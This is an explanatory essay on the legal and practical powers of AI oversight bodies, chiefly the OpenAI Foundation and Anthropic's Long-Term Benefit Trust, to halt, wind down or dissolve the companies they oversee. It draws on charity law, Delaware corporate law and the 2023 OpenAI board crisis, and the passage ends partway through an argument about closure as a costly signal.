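# When an AI oversight body should end the project it oversees

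## What it means for an oversight body to end a project

An oversight body is a board, trust, committee or regulator that holds a project to some purpose other than the project's own growth. The project may be a company, a research programme or the building of a single system. Charity trustees and hospital directors do this kind of work, and AI developers have set up their own oversight bodies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes several, including Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, and a Microsoft committee that advises the company's leadership on AI.

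An AI oversight body mostly deals with how a project should proceed. But if the project no longer serves the purpose the body is there to protect, the body may have to consider ending the project, and perhaps itself too. People use words like "stop" and "shut down" for quite different acts, which need to be distinguished before anyone can argue about them.

### From advice to dissolution

These are the decisions an oversight body might reach, starting with the mildest.

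| Decision | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Nothing, unless managers agree | The project as planned |
| Delay | One step, until a date or a condition | Everything else |
| Halt a release | The launch of one system | Research, training, sales of older systems |
| Pause training | The making of a new system | The company and its existing products |
| End a programme | One line of work, for good | The organisation and its other work |
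| Dissolve the company | The legal organisation | Possibly the work, in the hands of whoever receives the assets |
| Dissolve itself | Oversight by this body | The project |

Advice differs from everything below it in the table because the people running the project can ignore it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, does not count a power to warn, audit or recommend as control. It says control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. Few AI ethics boards come close to meeting that standard. A company can sign a contract that makes an outside board's decisions binding, but Schuett and colleagues point out that the board still cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence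 of defiance is liability under the contract. In 2023 they knew of only one AI ethics board with binding powers, Meta's, and it rules on social media posts, not on whether Meta should build something.

A halt stops one release, training run or activity, but the project continues. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor inside each leading AI laboratory, with authority to stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. That would be much more authority than any laboratory's outside evaluators have now. Stopping any of these actions would still be a halt, because the laboratory could stay in business even if the supervisor stopped all three.

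Ending a programme means that nobody plans to restart it. A wind-down is the orderly closing of the work. It need not change anyone's legal status, since a company can abandon a line of research and go on selling other things. Dissolution is the permanent legal end of an organisation, with its debts paid and its assets passed on. In Delaware, the American state whose company law governs many AI developers, directors usually cannot dissolve a company by themselves. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a majority of the whole board must first pass a resolution, and the holders of a majority of the voting stock must then approve it. Stockholders can also act without the board if everyone with a vote consents in writing. A majority of the governing body can dissolve a corporation without stock, typically a nonprofit, if it has no voting members.

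A dissolved Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if a court so directs, to settle lawsuits, sell property and distribute what remains. It may not carry on its old business in that time, but someone else may. NCVO's *Reasons to close*, guidance from a membership body for English voluntary organisations, defines closure as the end of an organisation's activities and its removal from the registers, and adds that the work may continue in other forms. An AI company's assets would include its trained models, and a buyer could keep running them. So an oversight body that wants to end the work as well as the company also has to decide what happens to the models, the data and the staff.

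### Ending the project, ending the body

An oversight body can end the project it oversees. It can also dissolve itself, or its members can resign, while the project continues. The people who run the project can also end the body, which outsiders easily mistake for one of the other two.

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside council on the ethics of AI. On 4 April, after protests over two of the members, it added a note to the announcement (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*) saying "we're ending the council and going back to the drawing board". Google's AI work continued. According to Schuett and colleagues, boards made up of employees are especially at risk of being shut down this way because senior management can disband them at its discretion.

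The ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, is harder to classify. In 2022, nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. The members effectively ended the board themselves by resigning, but Axon had already shown that it would bypass them. Later that year, the company set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

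An oversight body can decide to end its project or to end itself. If managers disband it, the decision and the responsibility are theirs, even if the members provoked them or saw the dismissal coming and pressed on. A list of defunct ethics boards is therefore poor evidence that such boards are willing to end their projects or themselves.

An oversight body's survival can also conflict with its project's survival, as in a New York case about a specialist teaching hospital, the Manhattan Eye, Ear and Throat. Its directors wanted to close the hospital, sell the buildings to a cancer centre and a property developer, and spend the proceeds on small clinics in underserved parts of the city. Other hospital groups had offered to take control and keep the hospital open, but the directors rejected those offers as "giving the keys away". Their plan would have ended the project and kept the board in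 place, whereas the offers would have done roughly the reverse. The sale needed a court's approval, which the judge refused in *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hosp. v. Spitzer* (Fried, 1999). It appeared to him that the board had "confused preservation of the Hospital with preservation of the Board".

### Four reasons for an ending

Suppose donors found a charity to eradicate a parasitic disease from one region. Its trustees might later consider closing it because nobody has caught the disease for a decade and the charity has achieved its purpose. Or they might learn that it can't achieve its purpose, because the parasite also lives in wild animals and will always return from them. The project might even work against its purpose if years of mass treatment have bred parasites that resist the only cheap drug, so that each new round makes eradication less likely. Or the government might have started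 a programme that serves the purpose better because it reaches every village, and the charity is competing with it for the same nurses.

Charity regulators recognise these situations. In a 2016 talk, *Sarah Atkinson speech at ICSA annual conference*, Atkinson, an official of the charity regulator for England and Wales, gave almost the same example, a charity that treats a disease that has "since been eradicated" in its area. *Closing your charity*, by the Scottish regulator OSCR, lists as its first reason for closing that a charity has achieved its purposes.

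English law has similar grounds to all four in its rules on when property given for one charitable purpose can go to another. The rules are in Part 6 of the Charities Act 2011, *Cy-près powers and assistance and supervision of charities by court and Commission*, in its 2022 version. ("Cy-près" is old legal French for "as near as possible".) They allow a change when, for example, the charity has fulfilled its original purposes as far as it can, nobody can carry them out, or they have "been adequately provided for by other means". They also allow one when the purposes have ceased to be charitable in law because they are "useless or harmful to the community". This last ground matches only loosely, because it concerns a purpose that has itself become harmful, whereas the charity with the drug-resistant parasites has an excellent purpose and a harmful programme. Trustees should replace a harmful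 purpose, but they should stop a harmful programme in order to serve the purpose they already have.

The reasons also differ in urgency. Trustees who think the disease is gone can spend another year checking for cases, but if their treatment is breeding resistance, every month of an orderly wind-down does more damage. Trustees can easily mistake a goal that has not been achieved yet for one that cannot be achieved. To judge whether someone else would do better, they have to compare an organisation they know well with one they see only from outside.

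A reason for ending something also doesn't settle what to end. The trustees who discover resistance could stop using the drug and pay for clean wells instead, which would end a programme but keep the charity going.

Charities also close for more ordinary reasons. NCVO mentions a shortage of suitable trustees, a founder with no successor, and finances that look unsustainable in the long run. These bear on the purpose only indirectly, since an organisation that has run out of money cannot pursue its purpose, but another might take over the work. The hospital's directors cited financial trouble, and there was some. But Fried found that they had not first established that the city did not need the hospital or that the hospital could not survive. They produced their reasons after the cancer centre had made its offer, with help from an adviser who stood to earn one per cent of any sale.

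### Legal forms, and duties to a purpose

Directors of an ordinary company ultimately work for its stockholders. In three other legal forms that recur in AI governance, directors also have some obligation to a purpose.

A charity has no owners. The *Charities Act 2011* defines a charity in England and Wales as an institution "established for charitable purposes only", and its trustees must make sure that it carries out those purposes for the public benefit (Charity Commission, *The essential trustee*). Trustees who want to close a charity must decide that closing is in its best interest, pay its debts, and then use the remaining money as its rules require or, if it has no rules for this, generally for its purposes (Charity Commission, *How to close a charity*). Closing can be in a charity's best interest because its interests are its purposes. Charities exist to advance those purposes, "not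 to perpetuate themselves", according to *Thinking about closing your charity*, a guide by the law firm Bates Wells.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with owners, and its charter names one or more public benefits. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, its directors must balance those benefits against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only stockholders, not the public, can sue if the directors fail to do this, and those suing must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

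Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes Delaware's first ruling on what the balancing duty means in a sale of control, issued on 29 July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their education, was running out of cash. Its directors accepted a rescue loan that the lenders could convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. The loan could raise the lenders' stake from about 25 to about 85 per cent, and other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have that single goal. He dismissed the claim under a statute that protects decisions that are informed, disinterested and not so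 bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". He left open whether courts might apply a stricter test in a later case.

MPower's directors were trying to save their company rather than close it, but the reasoning allows such directors to accept less for stockholders for the sake of the public benefit. It does not require them to, and they would still need the stockholders' vote to dissolve the company.

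In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for a stated purpose instead of for named beneficiaries, so there are no beneficiaries to complain if the trustees neglect that purpose. Under Delaware's statute, as Counsel Stack publishes it, the trust's terms or a court can appoint an "enforcer" to hold the trustees to the purpose. Anthropic has a trust of this kind, which elects some of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, the company and groups of its long-standing stockholders may enforce it. This is awkward because both would have a good deal to lose if the project ended.

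Some American courts refer to nonprofit directors' "duty of obedience" to the organisation's mission. Not every authority treats it as a separate duty; vLex's *Nonprofit Governance* notes that a draft of the American Law Institute's principles avoids the term. Fried relied on the duty and concluded that a board must first try to preserve its original mission and should turn away from it only as "a carefully chosen option of last resort".

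Whether a duty to the founding purpose allows an oversight body to end a project depends largely on how the founders worded that purpose. The hospital's certificate of incorporation committed it to running a hospital, which closing it would not fulfil. A charity founded to eradicate a disease exists to achieve a result, and its trustees' duty to that purpose may require them to close it. AI developers' purposes can combine an activity and a result. Anthropic's, which Morley and colleagues quote, commits the company to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but does not establish which takes priority when the two conflict.

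### Where opinions divide

People take four broad positions on that conflict. Some hold that an oversight body must be willing to close the company if the mission requires it. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, reportedly told the company's executives in November 2023 that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Others reply that the body should let the project continue, because rival developers would do the same work anyway, perhaps less carefully. Advocates of end dates and stopping rules want the body to write down in advance what would make it stop, so that nobody has to decide this under pressure. Others would leave the decision to outsiders such as regulators, courts and legislatures. Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact: whether stopping one project stops the activity or only moves it elsewhere, whether an oversight body can enforce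 its decision against people who want to continue, and how people later judge whether an ending was a success.

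## What the oversight bodies of AI companies can end

OpenAI and Anthropic each let a body with a public mission choose most or all of the company's directors. Those directors could stop the training of new models by an ordinary vote. On the published terms, neither body can dissolve its company alone, because dissolution requires a majority of the stockholders' votes as well as the directors' approval. At Anthropic, the founders hold that majority. Early on, OpenAI did plan for one situation in which it would stop its main work but continue to exist.

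### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI described that situation in its 2018 charter, which gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI intends to try to build AGI itself, but it would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". The purpose is therefore a result, like the eradication of a disease, and OpenAI could in principle serve it by letting someone else build AGI. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI-safety advocates critical of OpenAI's later restructuring, notes that the company sometimes describes its mission as building AGI.

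OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but typically the other project would need a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

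OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, or whose forecast of the rival's chances would count. The promise also applies only if the rival is ahead. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2026 that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Someone who believes that can accept that a rival will probably succeed within two years and still see no reason to stop, because OpenAI would succeed first.

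Keeping the promise wouldn't close the company either. OpenAI would need staff and computers to assist anyone, so it would end a programme and give the organisation a new task. A board that wanted to continue the programme could cite the charter's claim that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not have enough effect.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's earlier account of its structure, listed the promise and a cap on shareholders' returns as ways of keeping the company's incentives sound. OpenAI dropped the cap in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, since its new principles left the promise out. But the charter on OpenAI's website still included the promise in September, and Not For Private Gain asked the company whether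 it remained committed.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company to publish its charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a somewhat stronger commitment, to use the charter's principles in carrying out the mission. Neither state announced a procedure for deciding whether a rival has met the charter's conditions.

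### What the Foundation and its committee can do

Both states negotiated these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. Until then, the board of a nonprofit had controlled OpenAI's commercial business, a limited liability company. The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and holds 26 per cent of the equity, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

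The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove directors. (The memorandum uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint, so other stockholders may also have some power to remove directors.) The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or go through a "Deemed Liquidation Event", which in venture finance usually means a merger or a sale of the business. The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's control, but the memorandum gives it no explicit power to end the company.

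The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the most direct power to halt anything. It can make the company take safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when the release would be within the company's own risk thresholds. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee.

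It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. It oversees safety practices in both developing and releasing models, and a contract gives it a right of approval over company actions related to safety and security. The committee could argue that these powers cover training. However, the most severe measure in the memorandum is halting a release, and OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security matter.

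Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and he reported no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can postpone a release, but the committee hasn't had to show that it can prevent one permanently. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

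The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to stop developing a model once it reaches "critical" capabilities in biological and chemical research, hacking or AI research. In May 2026, the company published another framework to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI left the commitment to stop out of this newer framework, which is the one that exposes the company to penalties in California.

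### Whether the old board lost a power to shut OpenAI down

Not For Private Gain calls the remaining safeguards "notably weaker" than those in OpenAI's original structure. A more specific complaint would be that the Foundation lacks the old board's power to shut OpenAI down. Whether this is true depends on what "shut down" means.

If ending the project means ending the work, the Foundation still has that power, because it can appoint directors who will order the company to stop training models. The old board could have given the same order to the business it controlled. It did use its control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and had to reverse the decision within days because of pressure from staff and investors rather than any gap in its legal powers.

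If ending a project means legally dissolving the business, OpenAI's restructuring probably weakened the nonprofit's power to do so. Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability company decide by private agreement who may dissolve it. If OpenAI's agreement left this to the nonprofit, the old board could have dissolved the business without asking investors. The business is now a corporation, so its stockholders must vote on dissolving it. The Foundation's right to approve a sale or liquidation doesn't make up for this, because it only lets the Foundation block one.

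The restructuring also changed what the company's directors must consider. They now have a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests, except on safety and security issues, where they may consider only the mission. If they wanted to close the company because its models had become too dangerous to control, that would plainly be a safety issue, and they could ignore investors' losses. They might also want to close it because a rival would do the job better or because the mission was complete. Those reasons might have nothing to do with safety, in which case the directors would have to take investors' losses into account. The Foundation's own directors still owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public in every case.

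### One group of people on two boards

The Foundation's right to replace the company's directors would matter more if different people sat on the two boards. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. OpenAI had added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards that July. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

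The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September and appears to meet that condition. He can observe the company's board meetings but can't vote in them.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to replace a company board that refused a closure, they would have to vote to remove themselves. The overlap could speed up a closure, since directors who favoured one would control both boards. But directors who have approved the company's plans as members of its board are unlikely to judge them very differently when they meet as the Foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The California Attorney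 General required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training.

The Foundation also seems poorly equipped to decide that the company should close. Its committee members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

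### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, described the structure it would have once listed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public investors buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9 per cent of the votes on those matters.

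The trust has five seats. In October, four people held seats: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share lapses once their group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

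Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted directors to balance stockholders' interests and the public benefit at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond Anthropic. Closing the company would be such a juncture, but the trustees cannot order that or any other halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a blog post on the prospectus, reports that Anthropic explicitly denies the trust authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise the company and choose directors who may agree with them.

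Once elected, those directors have the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, and they have wide freedom to decide whether Anthropic is serving its purpose. Experts in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) observed that the company can largely choose how to measure its benefit to society. Directors could use that freedom to justify stopping a project, but it also makes it hard for anyone to show that they should have stopped one.

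The trust does get some warning of important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, described the company's certificate of incorporation shortly before the prospectus appeared. Under the certificate, the company had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. The trust's directors could then try to prevent a sale. The post also mentions an unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

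### How stockholders can end the trust

The lawyers who helped design Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not want its trustees to have unlimited power. Morley and colleagues describe a supermajority of stockholders as a safeguard against the trustees, with the required share growing over time. Critics saw this as a serious weakness. According to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and Anthropic hadn't published the terms on which they could do so.

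In October 2026, loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stockholders. So loops inferred that stockholders' power to end the trust must come from the trust agreement, which was still unpublished.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor (not the judge in the New York hospital case), thinks Anthropic's trust is workable because investors can end it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) describes a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter that compares Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's nonprofit directors with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom Unilever accepted when it bought the ice cream company in 2000. In 2021, those directors decided not to renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Unilever could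 not easily remove them, so it gave the licensee permanent rights the following year and later spun off its whole ice cream business. At Anthropic, by contrast, a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Fried expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly object to their plans.

That may be sensible for most disputes, but investors would have more reason to object to dissolution than to almost anything else a trustee could propose. If Fried is right about how trustees will behave, they will rarely pursue a closure that investors oppose. OpenAI's investors have no equivalent power over the Foundation. They would also find it difficult to do what Unilever did and sell the business without its overseers' consent, because the Foundation has to approve any sale of material assets.

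Fried and Reiter wrote before Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes special shares for founders and employees. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to use them as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust could not end the project unless the people building it accepted the decision.

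### Who would have to vote yes

If new evidence convinced Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors that each new model is harder to control than the last, they might conclude that their companies should close permanently. Under Delaware law, a majority of each company's whole board would then have to approve the closure, followed by holders of a majority of its voting stock. Written consent from every stockholder would be a shortcut, but neither company could realistically get it.

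At Anthropic, unless its certificate sets special terms for dissolution, the steps would be as follows.

1. The trustees would make sure that the four directors they elect were willing to close the company, and replace any who were not.
2. Four of the seven directors would have to vote for dissolution. The trust elects exactly that many, but in early October one of its seats was empty. Its other three directors would have needed a vote from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, or Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.
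3. The stockholders would then vote. The founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough to approve the dissolution even if every public investor objected, and nothing could pass without it. The trust would have no vote, because its share doesn't count on general stockholder matters.

A majority of the founders, which means four people while all seven remain, decides how to cast their share of the votes. If they can't reach a majority, their share follows the split among Class A votes, so public investors can affect the result. Assuming the founders' votes divide in proportion to the Class A votes cast, a bare majority of Class A holders is enough if they all vote. If only 70 per cent vote, about 59 per cent of those voting must be in favour, because an absent stockholder in effect votes no. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which is roughly a tenth of the company on Lichtenberg's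 figures.

As few as six people could therefore dissolve Anthropic: the two Amodeis, who are both directors and founders, two more directors and two more founders. At least one of the four directors would have to be elected by the trust, because the three directors it doesn't elect are one short of a majority. The trust's directors can block a dissolution if they vote together, but they can't dissolve the company on their own.

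At OpenAI, the Foundation's board would first decide to dissolve the company. The company's directors would then pass a resolution, and the Foundation could replace them if they refused. Finally, stockholders with a majority of the votes would have to approve. If votes are proportional to equity, the Foundation has 26 per cent and would need support from holders of roughly another 24 per cent. The memorandum does not set out how each class of shares would vote on a dissolution, so the Foundation may have more or less influence than that.

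Other requirements depend on what happens to the assets. Selling the models would require the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation would also have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Dissolution is not listed as requiring this notice, but OpenAI has agreed to meet the attorney general's office regularly and would find it hard to keep such a plan secret. After a dissolution, the Foundation would still exist and hold its share of whatever remained, and its board would have to decide separately whether to close it.

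### Stopping the work without dissolving the company

If the same directors decided only to stop training new models, they wouldn't need a stockholder vote. Four votes on Anthropic's board would be enough. Only the trust elects and removes the four directors who would cast them, so the founders could not use their ordinary votes to remove those directors. The founders would have to persuade the trustees to choose different directors, or use whatever power they and the employees have to overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the company's board could order the stop, and the Foundation could replace directors who refused.

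A company that stopped training models could survive for a while. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it could keep selling its existing models. But by Mowshowitz's count, it has also committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power and has $131 billion in hand. It would still owe that money if it stopped training, unless its suppliers released it or it found another use for the computers. Anthropic has also told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A long stop could therefore lead to a wind-down, with lenders and suppliers deciding much of the timetable. The commitments would also make a formal dissolution harder, because a company has to deal with its debts before its stockholders receive anything.

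A decision to stop training is also much easier to reverse than a dissolution. The next board could vote to restart training with the same staff and models, if they were still there. Directors who wanted the stop to be permanent would have to sell, lock away or destroy the models, and selling substantially all of a Delaware company's assets generally requires a stockholder vote. OpenAI's directors could face the same requirement if the company kept its promise to assist a safer project. They could lend that project engineers and computing power on their own authority, but they would probably need the stockholders' consent to sell it the whole business.

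This is how the powers are divided.

| Body | Power to halt | Power to dissolve the company | Who can remove the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Indirect, by appointing and removing company directors | Can approve or block a major sale; needs other stockholders to dissolve, if votes follow equity | Investors have no known power to; the board can give up its own control |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt releases; power over training unclear | None | The Foundation's board, with notice to California if it materially changes the committee's authority |
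| OpenAI's company board | Can stop training and releases | Can propose it to stockholders | The Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, through the four directors it elects | No vote; its directors can propose or block | A supermajority of stockholders, according to Fried and Reiter; founders and employees can overrule it, according to Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's board | Can stop training and releases | Can propose it to stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority | The trust for four seats; stockholders, with a founder majority, for three |

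## The case for being willing to close the company

Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust can close its company without other people's votes, but some people think such bodies should be willing to try. The best-known statement of this view came from Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, in November 2023. She and three other directors had just dismissed Sam Altman, and staff were threatening to leave. When a lawyer for OpenAI said the dismissal could lead to the company's collapse, Toner replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission."

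Toner explained herself the next month in a Wall Street Journal interview, which appears in Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. She said the lawyer had claimed that the directors would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart, and so had to resign immediately. She saw this as an "intimidation tactic". She argued that AGI could benefit humanity without OpenAI, so the company's survival was not by definition necessary to the mission. She added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going.

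An anonymous critic later accused Toner of lying, because she had also said that the board did not want OpenAI to fall apart. Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, replied that the critic had confused what the board preferred with what it was prepared to do in the worst case. The two are compatible, just as the trustees of a disease charity can hope to run it for another twenty years and still be ready to close it if its drug starts breeding resistant parasites.

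Marcus thinks the board's decision to reinstate Altman proves that it preferred to keep the company alive. It probably does, but the directors didn't think they were in an emergency, so the decision doesn't show whether they would have closed OpenAI in one. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had also voted to dismiss Altman. He accepted Toner's principle when he said in a 2025 deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission, but he said it definitely would not have been in November 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that he later testified he had backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed.

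Nobody on the board had proposed closing OpenAI. Toner said the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, and she wrote after stepping down that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Robison reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023). Even if ending the project had been right, a collapse would have been a poor way to do it, because the staff would have taken their skills elsewhere and nobody would have planned what happened to the models.

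### The company as a means

Toner's reply to the lawyer rests on an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. An oversight body's job is to protect a purpose.
2. The company matters to the body only as a means to that purpose.
3. In some circumstances, closing the company would serve the purpose better than keeping it open.
4. Therefore, the body should be willing to close the company in those circumstances.

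Toner has described OpenAI's old board similarly. She said in a 2024 interview that it existed to make sure "that the company's public good mission was primary", according to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*.

The second premise is close to the legal position of the OpenAI Foundation's directors. It fits directors of a public benefit corporation less well, because they must usually balance the mission against other interests, which makes the company more than a means. The third premise is modest, since rejecting it requires believing that the company's survival serves the purpose no matter what the company does. That belief is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, under which helping someone else build AGI counts as success.

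The argument is hard to fault, but it proves less than its supporters might like, because it doesn't establish how often such circumstances arise. Someone who thinks that rivals would take over the work can accept all four steps and still conclude that a board should almost never close a company. The argument also doesn't excuse carelessness, since directors who may lawfully close a company on purpose can still breach their duties by wrecking it through a badly planned dismissal. OpenAI's lawyer may have been wrong about the mission but right that the directors had to take care.

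A body that accepts the argument also has to be able to discuss closure. An old criticism of AI ethics is that its institutions discuss how to build a system but never whether to. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark (2019), in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, studied prominent public statements of values for ethical AI. They argued that the assumptions behind these statements allow some conversations while "forestalling alternative visions", and that the statements borrow critics' language but use it within a "technologically deterministic" outlook, which treats the technology's arrival as more or less given. Someone with that outlook has little reason to ask whether a system should exist.

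Greene and colleagues were writing about statements of values, not boards with legal powers, and OpenAI's safety committee can at least refuse a release. But a committee that reviews one model after another could easily go years without asking whether the company should be making them. Its members would have to put the question on the agenda themselves, probably against the wishes of the people who prepare their briefing papers.

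### What a last resort does for milder orders

A board that never expects to close its company might still want people to think it could. Suppose it orders the company to delay a model, and the managers threaten to resign and take the staff with them. The reasoning is then:

1. Managers can resist an order by threatening to bring down the company.
2. If the board will never accept the end of the company, it has to give in to any such threat that it believes.
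3. If everyone knows this, managers can defeat even a mild order, provided they care enough about it.
4. Therefore, a board has to be willing to lose the company if it wants to be sure of enforcing its milder orders.

By Toner's account, OpenAI's lawyer tried to put the board in roughly this position. If Toner had agreed that the company must survive no matter what, she would have had to accept whatever the staff demanded. With her reply, she tried to make the threat ineffective.

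Even a small chance of closure can affect managers' behaviour. Imagine a company is worth $500 billion and a delay ordered by its oversight board would cost it $2 billion. Managers who care only about the company's value do better to obey if they think defiance carries more than a 0.4 per cent chance of closure, because 0.4 per cent of $500 billion is $2 billion. If they know the chance is zero, the board needs another way to make them obey.

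Boards usually have other ways to put pressure on managers, such as the power to dismiss them, and most orders never lead to a confrontation. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee says it has obtained delays without pushback, and nobody has suggested that it threatened to close the company to get them. Being willing to close the company matters mainly when the staff side with the managers and dismissal stops working.

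The threat to close the company also has to be believable. Closing a company because it released a model two weeks early would usually harm its purpose more than the release did, and the managers would know that. Willingness to close therefore strengthens orders about grave dangers but does little for other orders. It can also backfire, since investors who expect a board to use its last resort will want a way to remove the board first, which Anthropic's stockholders reportedly have.

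### Closing as a costly signal

A closure might also affect people outside the company. AI developers often warn that AI could be catastrophic, and they go on building it. Listeners may suspect that the warnings are a way to advertise the technology or to bring in rules that burden competitors. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes the general problem: people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know when others know that they have an incentive to bluff. They can solve it by doing something so expensive that a bluffer would be unlikely to copy them. Applied to AI companies, the argument is:

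1. Listeners discount a developer's warnings because a developer that didn't believe them might say the same things.
2. A developer that didn't believe them would not give up a valuable business.
3. So if a developer closes a valuable business because of the danger, listeners learn that it believes its warnings.
4. Governments and rivals are more likely to act on a warning that they know is sincere.
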